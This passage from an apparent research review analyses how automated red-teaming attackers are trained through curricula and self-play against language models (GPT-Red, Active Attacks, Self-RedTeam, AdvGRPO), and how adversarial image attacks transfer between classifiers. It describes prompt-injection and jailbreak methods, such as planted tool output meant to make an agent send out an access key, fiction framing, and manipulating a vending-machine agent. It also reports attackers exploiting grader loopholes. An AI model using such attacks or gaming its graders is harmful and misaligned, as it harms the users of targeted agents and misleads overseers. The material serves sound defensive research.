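| Claude 3.5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 83 |

The attacker trained only on undefended Llama beat Meta-SecAlign-8B, the defended version of the same model, 43% of the time, but almost never beat the other models in the table. An attacker can evidently learn to get past a defence by training without it, at least on these simple one-step tasks. A second stage of training on Meta-SecAlign-8B would have given the attacker plenty of successes to learn from. Wen and colleagues describe such a second stage only for GPT-4o, where the attacker's success rate started at zero.

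Attacks don't always carry over between models in the same family. The attacker trained with GPT-5-mini beat that model 92% of the time but never beat GPT-5. Attacks did carry over well in both directions between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which belong to different families.

The table also shows why ranking models by robustness is difficult. The attacker trained with Meta-SecAlign-8B did better against Claude 3.5 than against GPT-4o, while the one trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better against GPT-4o. Which model is harder to attack next therefore depends on what the attacker has already learned. Yin and colleagues' check accounts for this by testing the attacker itself, but they still assume a fixed ranking when they choose the "most robust" candidate.

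Model family could still explain part of the results in *Climbing the Hill*. GPT-5-nano is more robust than GPT-4o-mini, but it is also closer in generation to Luna and Terra. Every successful curriculum for Luna and Terra used only OpenAI's models from GPT-5 onwards. A first stage on another company's model, about as robust as GPT-5-nano, would have helped to separate the effect of robustness from that of family. However, the further training on Muse-Spark-1.2 shows that practice on OpenAI's models can prepare an attacker for one of Meta's.

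Luna and Terra may also share a defence. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, its own automated attacker, and both models presumably learned to block similar attacks. If so, an attacker that trains on Luna would have to get past much of Terra's defence from the start, but Luna would apply it less reliably. This resembles the stage that worked in Go, where the target had its complete defence but searched only 4 positions per move. GPT-4o-mini had some protection too, because OpenAI had trained it to give planted instructions less weight, but that training took place two years earlier and covered older attacks.

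GPT-4o-mini may also have failed as a first stage because of chance. Wen and colleagues found that an attacker usually settled on one approach, which could differ between runs. Another run on GPT-4o-mini might have found a calmer approach that sometimes worked on Luna. Yin and colleagues give one result for each curriculum, so the effect of chance is unknown, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 1.4% and 87.5%.

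The comparison for Terra has another problem. The successful curriculum had three stages and the unsuccessful one had two, but Yin and colleagues don't report how much training each stage received, and they have no control matched for total training. Extra training on GPT-5-nano would probably have added little once the attacker was beating it regularly, but extra training on Terra might have helped.

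The success rate of the attacker that went straight from GPT-5-nano to Terra rose from zero to 1.2% on the GitHub tasks. The attacker that had trained on Luna started its Terra stage only slightly higher, at 1.9%, but its successes covered eleven tasks instead of four. By the researchers' check, the attacker that skipped Luna was now ready for another round on Terra, but they report none. The Luna stage clearly made training on Terra much faster, but a longer run without it might also have succeeded.

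## Targets that are strengthened while the attacker trains

The researchers who attacked Luna and Terra had to find a suitable model for each stage, and GPT-4o-mini turned out to be a poor choice. A developer who controls the target can avoid this search. The attacker starts on a target it can already beat, and the developer trains that target to resist the attacks the attacker finds. The target becomes harder to beat as the attacker improves, so the curriculum forms without anyone choosing the stages.

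Once the target has learned to ignore the firm orders from the exercise example, those orders earn the attacker no reward, and it has to find another kind of attack. It may not find one, and if the target improves too quickly, the attacker can end up in a cold start halfway through training.

### Attacking, patching and attacking again

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, alternate between training the attacker and training the target. Their attacker is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that writes short prompts for a chat model, which they call the victim. A classifier estimates the probability that the victim's reply is harmful, and this probability is the attacker's reward. After every 1,000 training steps, they do the following:

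1. Collect all the prompts so far that drew harmful replies, and have the victim write a refusal to each.
2. Train the victim on these refusals.
3. Reset the attacker to its starting state and clear its record of past attempts.
4. Train the attacker again, now against the patched victim.

Five attackers train in turn over a total of 5,000 steps, with the target patched between rounds. A final attacker then learns to imitate the successful prompts from all five rounds.

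Most of the experiments use a training method called GFlowNet, which aims for a range of good prompts instead of the single best one. Ideally, the attacker writes each prompt with a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × exp(r/β)

where r is the prompt's expected reward and β is 0.1. Suppose that a familiar attack has a reward of 0.9 and an undiscovered one has 0.6, and that the starting model is equally likely to write either. The familiar attack then gets exp(3), or about 20 times, the weight of the other. If patching cuts its reward to 0.1, the undiscovered attack gets exp(5), or about 150 times, the weight of the familiar one.

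GFlowNet attackers tend to stop exploring once they find an easy attack, so before the patch the attacker may write the second attack less often than the theoretical rate of about one time in 21. Yun and colleagues show sample prompts from an ordinary GFlowNet attacker that were all about finding out where somebody lives. When the target was patched during training, the prompts covered six of the classifier's eleven categories of harm.

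Resetting the attacker keeps it from repeating its old attacks, but it also discards the skill it has gained. Although the targets get harder in sequence, each new attacker has to learn to beat its target from scratch. Training from scratch worked because the targets were weak. Before any patching, an ordinary GFlowNet attacker's prompts succeeded 97% of the time, averaged over four targets. Against a strong target, the first attacker would face a cold start, and so would its successors.

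### The figures behind a 400-fold gain

Yun and colleagues patched one copy of each victim with prompts from Active Attacks and another with prompts from an ordinary GFlowNet attacker that used the same number of queries. They then attacked each copy with the other method's prompts. The table shows the percentage of these attacks that succeeded.

| Victim | Active Attacks against the copy patched with GFlowNet prompts | GFlowNet against the copy patched with Active Attacks prompts |
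|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.28 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.80 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.17 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.32 | 0.26 |
| Average | 28.14 | 0.24 |

The abstract of *Active Attacks*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports a relative gain of more than 400 times, which is the ratio of the two numbers in the first row. That ratio means little because the divisor is almost zero. The same ratio is about 40 for Gemma and undefined for Llama. The difference between the columns varies less across victims, from 24 to 31 percentage points, although results for a single victim varied a lot between runs. For Qwen, the 31.28% had a standard deviation of about 26 points over three runs.

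The low rates in the last column partly result from the design. In its first round, Active Attacks is an ordinary GFlowNet attacker facing an unpatched victim, so its final patch already covers many of the attacks that such an attacker finds. The other column is more informative, and it shows that more than a quarter of the prompts from Active Attacks got past a victim that had learned to refuse the ordinary attacker's prompts.

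These prompts were more varied than the ordinary attacker's but no stronger. They succeeded against unpatched victims 89% of the time, compared with 97% for the ordinary attacker. Some of the variety came from the classifier's mistakes. For example, one prompt asked how doctors treat tetanus, and the classifier counted it as a successful attack because it mistook the correct answer for harmful specialist advice. As attackers use up the victim's real weaknesses, such errors presumably account for a larger share of the prompts that earn reward.

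Patching the victim added only about 6% to the training time. Yun and colleagues did not report a run with five fresh attackers against an unchanged victim. Each new attacker might have settled on a different attack by chance, so resetting the attacker could account for some of the variety. The researchers also tested the finished victims only with prompts from attackers that had trained on earlier versions. The victims resisted 99.7% of these prompts on average, but a new attacker trained on a finished victim might still succeed.

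### Training both sides at once

GPT-Red, OpenAI's internal attacker, learned through self-play, in which attacker and defender train against each other at the same time. OpenAI started it from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. In a typical round of prompt injection:

1. Choose an ordinary task for an AI agent, such as searching the web or editing code, and choose one defender from a collection of models.
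2. Give the attacker a goal, such as getting the agent to send an access key to an outside address, and one place to plant its text, usually the output of a single tool.
3. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender, then submit one final attack. Discard the test runs.
4. Check that the final attack is valid. If it isn't, the attacker's reward is 0.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender carry on with its task.
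6. Reward both sides and update both models.

The attacker earns its reward if a valid attack achieves the goal. The defender has to ignore the planted instruction and finish the user's task, so it can't do well by stopping work whenever something looks suspicious. For attempts to get forbidden answers from a chat model, a judge scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker is trained to raise this score and the defender to lower it.

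The validity check stops the attacker from winning by changing things that no real attacker controls, such as the user's own instruction files. Programs and language models check, for example, that the planted text has the format and length expected of the tool's output. In the chat tasks, OpenAI also rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation, since the answer would give the user no new information.

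These checks missed some loopholes. In one task, the defender's instructions banned Unicode symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading program counted as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers often exploit such edge cases. Like the tetanus question, these cases expose a weakness in the grading more than in the target.

*TriPlay-RL* (2026) tries to address this by training the judge as a third player. The judge learns from the defenders' replies to new attacks, and several expert evaluators label those replies by majority vote. A judge that improves during training should be harder to exploit than a fixed one if the votes are right.

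Letting the attacker test drafts probably makes a cold start less likely. After a test, the attacker often sees the defender's full response, the probabilities the defender gave to its words, and comments from judges. It can then revise a draft that nearly worked, and it can test many drafts in a single attempt. OpenAI found that, with the same number of queries, an untrained attacker succeeded more often when it revised drafts in sequence than when it wrote each one independently.

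### Whether the attacker really improves

In smaller experiments on chat tasks, OpenAI saved copies of the attacker and defender throughout self-play. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new approach, fell as the defender learned to block that approach, and rose again. The attacker made crude attempts to override the defender's instructions early on and later used more complex attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's reasoning.

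OpenAI then tested attackers from different points in training against earlier and later defenders. The later attackers nearly always did better, whichever defender they faced. The Go attacker's final attack failed on the early checkpoint 39. But OpenAI's defenders, like the targets in the nine rounds of Go training, probably changed mainly by learning to block attacks.

However, the later attackers had also trained for longer, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a changing defender made them better. OpenAI also trained some attackers against fixed defenders, and reports that these attackers did well against the defender they had trained on, did worse against unseen ones, and were more prone to mode collapse. But it marks this experiment as "not shown" and gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was or whether the runs were equally long.

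*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its intent. It is meant to make harmless requests look suspicious, to catch defenders that refuse too much. The model reasons privately before writing in either role.

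In eight runs, self-play produced attacks that were 21.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The fixed-defender attacker's attacks became less diverse during training and kept returning to a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when the original requests were unrelated. It also changed the intent of about half the requests, so some of its high success rate came from breaking the rules of the task.

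But a changing defender alone didn't keep attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning, self-play produced the least diverse attacks of all. They also didn't test whether self-play attackers beat unseen defenders more often, so that part of OpenAI's claim still depends on the experiment OpenAI didn't show.

GPT-Red did well outside its training tasks. In scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, it successfully attacked GPT-5.1 more often than human red-teamers or GPT-5.5 did, even though GPT-5.5 had the same ability to test drafts. In another exercise, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

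OpenAI also let GPT-Red attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it also for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The practice clearly carried over to the real system, although nothing suggests that the simulation was easier to beat. None of these tests compares self-play with equally long training on fixed targets.

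### One defender or many

OpenAI's preliminary experiments used only one defender, and the attacker often narrowed to a single class of attack even though the defender was also learning. With several defenders, especially ones robust to different attacks, the attacker learned to probe each defender for its weaknesses. OpenAI gives no figures for the runs with one defender.

OpenAI reported results from an early run with nine defenders, in which it took the attacks that had worked on each defender and tried them on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so the attacker had not simply found one that beat every defender. All nine defenders were frozen in this run, so the variety in attacks came from having different targets and not from patching them.

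RL-Hammer sends every attack to both its targets, which favours attacks that work on both. GPT-Red faces one defender per attempt and can test drafts on it first, so it can succeed with an attack that would fail against other defenders. A developer who wants a ready-made attack for an unknown model might prefer RL-Hammer's kind of reward. GPT-Red's approach seems better for finding as many different weaknesses as possible, if the attacker can query its target.

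### What the defender gains

Liu and colleagues prove that self-play would make the defender safe if it reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In their simplified game, an unsafe reply earns the defender −1 and a safe one earns at least 0. Suppose some prompt still gets an unsafe reply at equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's average reward at −1. Refusing everything would earn the defender at least 0, so it could do better by switching to that strategy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

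The proof does not show that training ever reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the judge approves of the reply. The proof also assumes that the attacker can choose any prompt. A real attacker that has narrowed to a few approaches can miss many unsafe replies while neither side appears to be improving.

Self-play made defenders more robust, but some attacks still succeeded. Liu and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that no longer refused harmful requests. They trained one copy by self-play and another on a fixed set of attacks, and gave both the same additional training on ordinary conversation. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded 24.0% of the time against the self-play model and 43.2% of the time against the model trained on fixed attacks. But the self-play model answered fewer of the harmless requests that were written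 to look harmful, 80.6% compared with 89.4%. In preliminary results on four other models, which still had their original safety training, self-play also worked better against disguised attacks.

OpenAI ran a similar comparison on its chat tasks. Defenders improved faster and ended up more robust when their attackers trained alongside them than when the attackers were untrained, whether or not the untrained attackers could test drafts. The result shows that training the attacker helps, but the comparison did not include an attacker trained beforehand on a fixed defender, which might have done as well.

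The defenders in GPT-Red's self-play were earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. It ranked a set of attacks by how often they worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back everything to do with coding agents and one dataset from each of the other areas, such as web search. On these held-back tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks.

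OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios. GPT-Red could test drafts, but it succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks from the competition, apart from one that the grader had wrongly marked as a success. It also resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The Hacker News (2026) reports, citing OpenAI, that GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injection.

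Much of this improvement probably came from training on GPT-Red's attacks, but OpenAI reports no version of GPT-5.6 trained without them. Newer models differ from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, and OpenAI had used attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2. Outsiders can't repeat the main tests because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use.

The rate below 4% measures how well GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red after training on its attacks, without GPT-Red training against GPT-5.6 in return. KataGo's defence against ring attacks also largely held under these conditions, until researchers trained the attacker further. The attackers in *Climbing the Hill* that trained on Luna and Terra beat Luna in most cases and Terra in nearly half, with ten attempts per case. These results are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because the tasks, models and number of attempts differed, but they show that resisting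 GPT-Red did not guarantee resistance to a new attacker.

### When the defender improves too quickly

Self-RedTeam trains both the attacker and the defender from the beginning. Its main experiments avoided a cold start because the model had lost its tendency to refuse, so the attacker won easily at first. A defender that starts out stronger may stay ahead of the attacker throughout training.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the defender dominated when both sides started without special training, because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Its method, AdvGRPO, therefore trains the attacker against a frozen defender first. The two models then train jointly, alternating every ten steps.

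They tested the effect of this first stage by leaving it out. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the finished defender, with the average and standard deviation of three runs.

| Benchmark | With the first stage | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 7.1 ± 1.5 |
| WildJailbreak | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 32.1 ± 16.9 |
| DAN | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 1.9 ± 0.6 | 3.1 ± 2.2 |

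All four differences favour the first stage, but with so few runs and such a wide spread, they could partly be due to chance. Both versions had 300 steps of joint training, so the attacker that went through the first stage had more training in total. Bullwinkel and colleagues also measured only the defender, and don't report how well the attackers from the two versions did against other models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues used a frozen GPT-4.1 as the defender when training only the attacker, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, as the defender in joint training. The attacker therefore seems to have practised on the stronger model first, the reverse of an easy-to-hard curriculum. They say that training against a relatively strong frozen defender produced attacks that worked better on unseen models, but they give no figures for this comparison. A strong defender was a reasonable choice here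 because the two Qwen 2.5 attackers had some successes to learn from at the start. Before training, they succeeded on 16% to 33% of requests to GPT-4.1 with a single prompt.

A third attacker, Qwen 3.5 9B, did start close to zero, succeeding on 0.0% of requests in one benchmark and 0.5% in another. Its own safety training held it back, as it often recognised the task as adversarial and declined to take part. A weaker target would not have helped much with this kind of cold start. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead gave the attacker extra reward for reasoning that stayed on the task and for prompts that kept to the goal. These rewards can differ between attempts even when every attack fails. The attacker began to improve after about ten steps and finished at 79.1% and 71.0%.

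Three methods of joint training have results for the same defender, Qwen 2.5 7B. AdvGame, by Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, trains separate attacker and defender models by comparing pairs of outputs instead of scoring each one alone. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of requests that the defender answered on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful.

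| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 95.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 93.6 |

AdvGRPO's defenders resisted more attacks than Self-RedTeam's and refused fewer harmless requests. This difference can't be attributed to the first stage alone, because the two methods also use different rewards and training algorithms, and Self-RedTeam uses one model as both attacker and defender. AdvGame's defender was the most robust overall but refused more harmless requests than AdvGRPO's. The larger attacker produced a more robust defender, though Bullwinkel and colleagues ran each version in this comparison only once.

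### Attackers that narrow anyway

AdvGRPO's attackers still showed mode collapse. In one experiment, an attacker trained against GPT-4.1 presented nearly every request as research for a thriller or crime novel, whatever the request was about. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried a bonus for varied output, like the one in PISmith. It slightly increased the variety of the attacks but cut their success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%, and a stronger bonus made the text incoherent. Another method kept word choice varied but did not change the attacker's approach.

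Both remedies reward unpredictable wording, but an attacker can keep varying its wording while telling the same kind of story. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding attempts that use a different strategy, or training against a more varied set of defenders. OpenAI's run with nine defenders supports the second idea, although that attacker could also test its drafts, which may have contributed to the result.

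The target in this experiment was frozen, so the attacker could keep using the same story. But Bullwinkel and colleagues, who trained attacker and defender together, also blame narrow attacks for their defenders' relatively poor results on DAN, a set of jailbreaks in a different style. They stopped joint training once the attacker's success levelled off, because neither side improved after that and the defender might overfit to the few attacks it was seeing.

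## Image attacks carried from less robust to more robust classifiers

Most of the attackers described so far kept training as their targets grew stronger, so it is hard to tell how much they gained from the easier targets alone. Attacks on image classifiers isolate direct transfer because researchers compute an attack on one model, apply it unchanged to another, and count how often it works.

### Computing an attack on a stand-in

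An adversarial example is an image altered slightly in a way that makes a classifier mislabel it. The perturbation budget limits the size of the alteration. A digital image stores each pixel's red, green and blue values as numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each number change by at most 8. Changes within 4/255 are very hard to see, while changes of 16/255 can leave visible noise.

With full access to a model, an attacker can compute an adversarial example by projected gradient descent (PGD):

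1. Calculate the gradient of the model's loss, which gives, for every number in the image, how much a small change would raise or lower the model's error.
2. Move every number one small step in the direction that raises the error.
3. Cut back any change that exceeds the budget, then repeat.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label.

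An attacker without access to the real target can craft adversarial examples on a stand-in. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, report that 30% to 70% of such examples also fooled the target in earlier studies. These rates are averages and are a poor guide to whether any one example will work. Katzir and Elovici trained 100 targets that differed from their stand-in only in their random starting parameters, then tried 100 different alterations of each of 1,000 images on all of them. The share of targets fooled depended mostly on which image was altered, and hardly at all on which alteration was used. They conclude that an attacker with only one attempt shouldn't rely on transfer. A developer measuring robustness usually needs only the average.

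### Why a little robustness helps

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested how the stand-in's own robustness affects transfer. They used ten copies of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, one with ordinary training and nine with adversarial training of increasing strength. The strength, ε, is the largest change to an image allowed in training, measured by its Euclidean length. With a budget of 16/255, they computed targeted attacks on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The table shows the percentage of attacks that worked on ordinary classifiers of other designs.

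| Target | Ordinary stand-in | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

The first three targets are convolutional networks, like the stand-in, and the best stand-in for them was only slightly robust. The best value of ε was higher for ViT and CLIP, which are transformers.

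Springer and colleagues think the reason is overlap in features, the patterns in an image that a network responds to. They altered images until the stand-in represented them much like another chosen image, then checked whether the target did the same. The match was closest with slightly robust stand-ins. An ordinary network seems to rely on many fragile patterns that other networks don't share, while a very robust one probably doesn't use fragile patterns, including those that ordinary targets depend on.

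Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the same rise and fall with two quantities that can be measured. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients of the stand-in F and the target G at the same image:

(∇ℓ_F · ∇ℓ_G) / (‖∇ℓ_F‖ ‖∇ℓ_G‖)

Gradient similarity is 1 when the same change to an image hurts both models most, and 0 when the changes that hurt each model most are unrelated. Smoothness describes how little the stand-in's gradient changes as the image changes. Zhang and colleagues measure it by σ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, averaged over many images. A lower σ means a smoother model.

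For an alteration δ, the stand-in's loss changes by roughly

∇ℓ_F · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The first term is the linear estimate from the gradient, and the second corrects for curvature and is at most ½σ‖δ‖². If σ is small, a direction that raises the loss at the original image keeps raising it farther from that image. If the target's gradient points the same way, the attack will probably work on both models.

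Adversarial training makes a model smoother, because training it to resist the worst alteration of size ε effectively adds a penalty of about ½σε² on curvature. In the experiments, light adversarial training improved smoothness quickly and further training added little, but the similarity between the model's gradients and those of ordinary targets kept falling. Attacks therefore transfer better at first, while the gain in smoothness is large, and then transfer worse.

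Zhang and colleagues suspect that similarity falls because the model trains on altered images that no longer resemble natural ones. Other ways of changing the training data also lowered similarity. One of these, label smoothing, which trains the model to be less certain of the correct label, made the stand-in smoother, but the attack's success rate on one target fell from 54% to 33%. Combining two training penalties that improved both smoothness and similarity raised the rate to 83%, so smoothness is evidently not enough without similarity.

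The balance also depends on the attack's budget. Raising it from 4/255 to 16/255 multiplies the gradient term by 4 and the curvature term by 16, so smoothness should matter more at large budgets. Consistent with this, the measured correlation between transfer and smoothness on the same target rose from 0.54 to 0.75, while the correlation with gradient similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.76.

The next table shows how the success rate of untargeted attacks varies with the choice of stand-in. The rates are percentages, averaged over four ordinary targets, on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

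| Stand-in | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.3 | 27.1 | 59.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 16.6 | 58.1 | 97.1 |

The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images in ten classes. At 4/255, the ordinary stand-in did better against two of the four targets, though the difference was negligible for one of them.

### Robust targets

The trade-off largely disappears against robust targets. Springer and colleagues also attacked classifiers with strong adversarial training (ε = 3). Attacks from the ordinary stand-in did not transfer to these classifiers, and more robust stand-ins produced substantially more successful attacks.

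Zhang and colleagues attacked two adversarially trained versions of VGG16. Attacks developed on an ordinary stand-in model fooled the lightly trained version 51% of the time and the more heavily trained one 22% of the time. When the stand-in had the same adversarial training as the target, the rates were 77% and 70%. Adversarial training made the stand-in's gradients more similar to a robust target's but slightly less similar to an ordinary target's.

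But a stand-in could work without the target's own defence. Attack images made using a stand-in trained with a penalty on large gradients, and never on attacks, fooled the lightly trained target 91% of the time. Sharing the target's defence could even make a stand-in less effective: when the target had been trained with label smoothing, a stand-in trained the same way did much worse than an ordinary one.

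In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) ran the fullest comparison of ordinary and robust models as both sources and targets of attacks. They computed untargeted attacks on four small networks and applied them to eight larger ones, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of every network. The table shows the targets' average accuracy in percent, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

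| Attack computed on | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.3 | 78.3 |
| Ordinary models | 48.09 | 32.88 |
| Adversarially trained models | 13.16 | 26.58 |

The robust stand-in beat its ordinary version in all 32 pairings with robust targets. Its advantage against ordinary targets was small and less consistent. For example, the ordinary DenseNet121 was a better stand-in than its robust version for the ordinary DenseNet201, a larger network of the same design.

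Awad and colleagues suggest that robust models share weaknesses because they rely on the same meaningful parts of an image. In one example, a robust network relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and background. They warn that if many developers use adversarial training, each robust model becomes a good model on which to develop attacks against the others.

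Their robust targets were not very strong, however. They were trained to resist changes of up to 2/255, and the attacks used 16/255. A direct attack at only 5/255 cut the robust DenseNet201's accuracy to under 10%. The 48.09% in the table therefore reflects how poor the ordinary stand-ins' attacks were more than how strong the targets were. A tester with only ordinary stand-ins would have badly overestimated these models' robustness.

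### Does more robustness make a better stand-in?

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, appear to contradict this. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by how well they resisted direct attack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used these ten as stand-ins for attacking all the other defended models. For nine attack methods, the correlation between a stand-in's robustness and the success of attacks made with it ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. They conclude that robustness is not a significant factor.

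With only ten stand-ins, a correlation of 0.5 can easily arise by chance, so the test doesn't rule out a moderate link. The test is also narrower than Awad and colleagues' because all ten stand-ins had defences. It covers only whether extra robustness helps a stand-in that already has some.

Fenaux and colleagues tested defended and undefended stand-ins separately. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the targets' error rate, averaged over the nine methods.

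| Stand-in | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Defended, least robust | 14.7 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Defended, median | 20.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Defended, most robust | 22.2 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

The two studies agree that a defended stand-in is better for attacking defended targets. Most earlier evaluations had used only undefended stand-ins, which on CIFAR-10 made the best attack on defended targets look much weaker than it was. That attack added 4.6 points to the error rate with an undefended stand-in, compared with 17.2 with a defended one.

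The papers conflict on undefended targets, where Awad and colleagues found that defended stand-ins did slightly better and Fenaux and colleagues found that they did far worse. The dataset can't explain the disagreement, because Fenaux and colleagues also got their result on ImageNet, which Awad and colleagues used.

How well the attacks transfer depends partly on the attack method. One of the nine methods, LGV, trains the stand-in further at a high learning rate before attacking. With stand-ins of median and highest robustness, LGV raised the error rate of undefended CIFAR-10 targets by 86 and 90 percentage points respectively, while most other methods raised it by less than 30. Fenaux and colleagues think the extra training removes much of the stand-in's defence.

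The budget is probably the main reason. Awad and colleagues allowed changes eight times as large as those their robust models had trained on. Fenaux and colleagues used 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, the same sizes used to test robustness in the benchmark their defended models came from. An attack that seldom fools its own stand-in produces few successful images to transfer. In the ImageNette results, the advantage of a robust stand-in also shrinks as the budget gets smaller. Rerunning Awad and colleagues' models at 4/255 and 8/255 would test this explanation directly.

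Awad and colleagues measured training strength differently from Springer and colleagues, so their models may not have been only slightly robust, as Springer and colleagues' best stand-ins were. Changing every number in a typical ImageNet input by 2/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 3, which is thirty times the ε of 0.1 that worked best on convolutional targets.

### Shared weaknesses or damaged images

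A large perturbation budget can also make transfer look better than it is. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that PGD attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary classifiers only 6.2% of the time at 16/255, while attacks from a robust Swin-B transformer fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time. They argue that such large changes may damage the image so much that many classifiers fail even without a shared weakness.

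This objection applies to Awad and colleagues' untargeted attacks. It applies less to Springer and colleagues' targeted attacks, because general damage to an image would rarely produce the specific wrong label a targeted attack needs.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues found little transfer at 4/255 between an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50, although the two have the same design. Attacks from the ordinary version fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time, and attacks in the other direction worked 5.6% of the time. Among four robust classifiers of different designs, attacks transferred 5.8% of the time on average. Direct attacks on these four succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time, so 5.8% is still a substantial fraction of what was possible.

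To check whether robust models share weaknesses, the researchers mapped which pixel values each classifier is sensitive to, and in which direction. The maps of robust classifiers resembled one another, while those of ordinary classifiers resembled neither one another nor the robust ones. So robust models do seem to share weaknesses, but at small budgets these are far less damaging than one would expect from an accuracy of 13.16%.

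### Practising on a weaker filter

The same researchers also tested purifiers, which are filters that clean an image before a classifier sees it. The simplest ones blur the image. Diffusion purifiers add noise and then use a generative model to remove it step by step, ideally removing the attack too. The table shows the percentage of images misclassified at 4/255, with the same classifier behind every purifier.

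| Attack computed with | Mean blur | DiffPure | MimicDiffusion | ContrastDiff | DCDefense | SSNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 13.0 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| No purifier | 31.4 | 6.0 | 24.8 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Mean blur | 100.0 | 7.4 | 44.4 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 13.2 |
| Three-step diffusion | 94.2 | 63.6 | 80.8 | 58.0 | 69.6 | 91.2 |

All the targets except the blur are diffusion purifiers. An attack that beat the blur every time did hardly better against most of them than an attack computed without a purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues think that the blur leaves many sensitive places in the image for an attack to change, and that a stronger purifier removes most of those changes.

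The three-step stand-in uses the same general kind of defence as the diffusion targets but much less computation; SSNI, for example, takes 150 denoising steps. This resembles the Go result in which an attacker made better progress against the finished target at low search than against a partly retrained copy. The comparison between the blur and the three-step purifier has a similar flaw, because they differ in strength as well as in kind. The shared classifier also makes transfer easier than it would be between separate systems, though that can't explain why the blur was such a poor stand-in.

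### From computed changes to learned attacks

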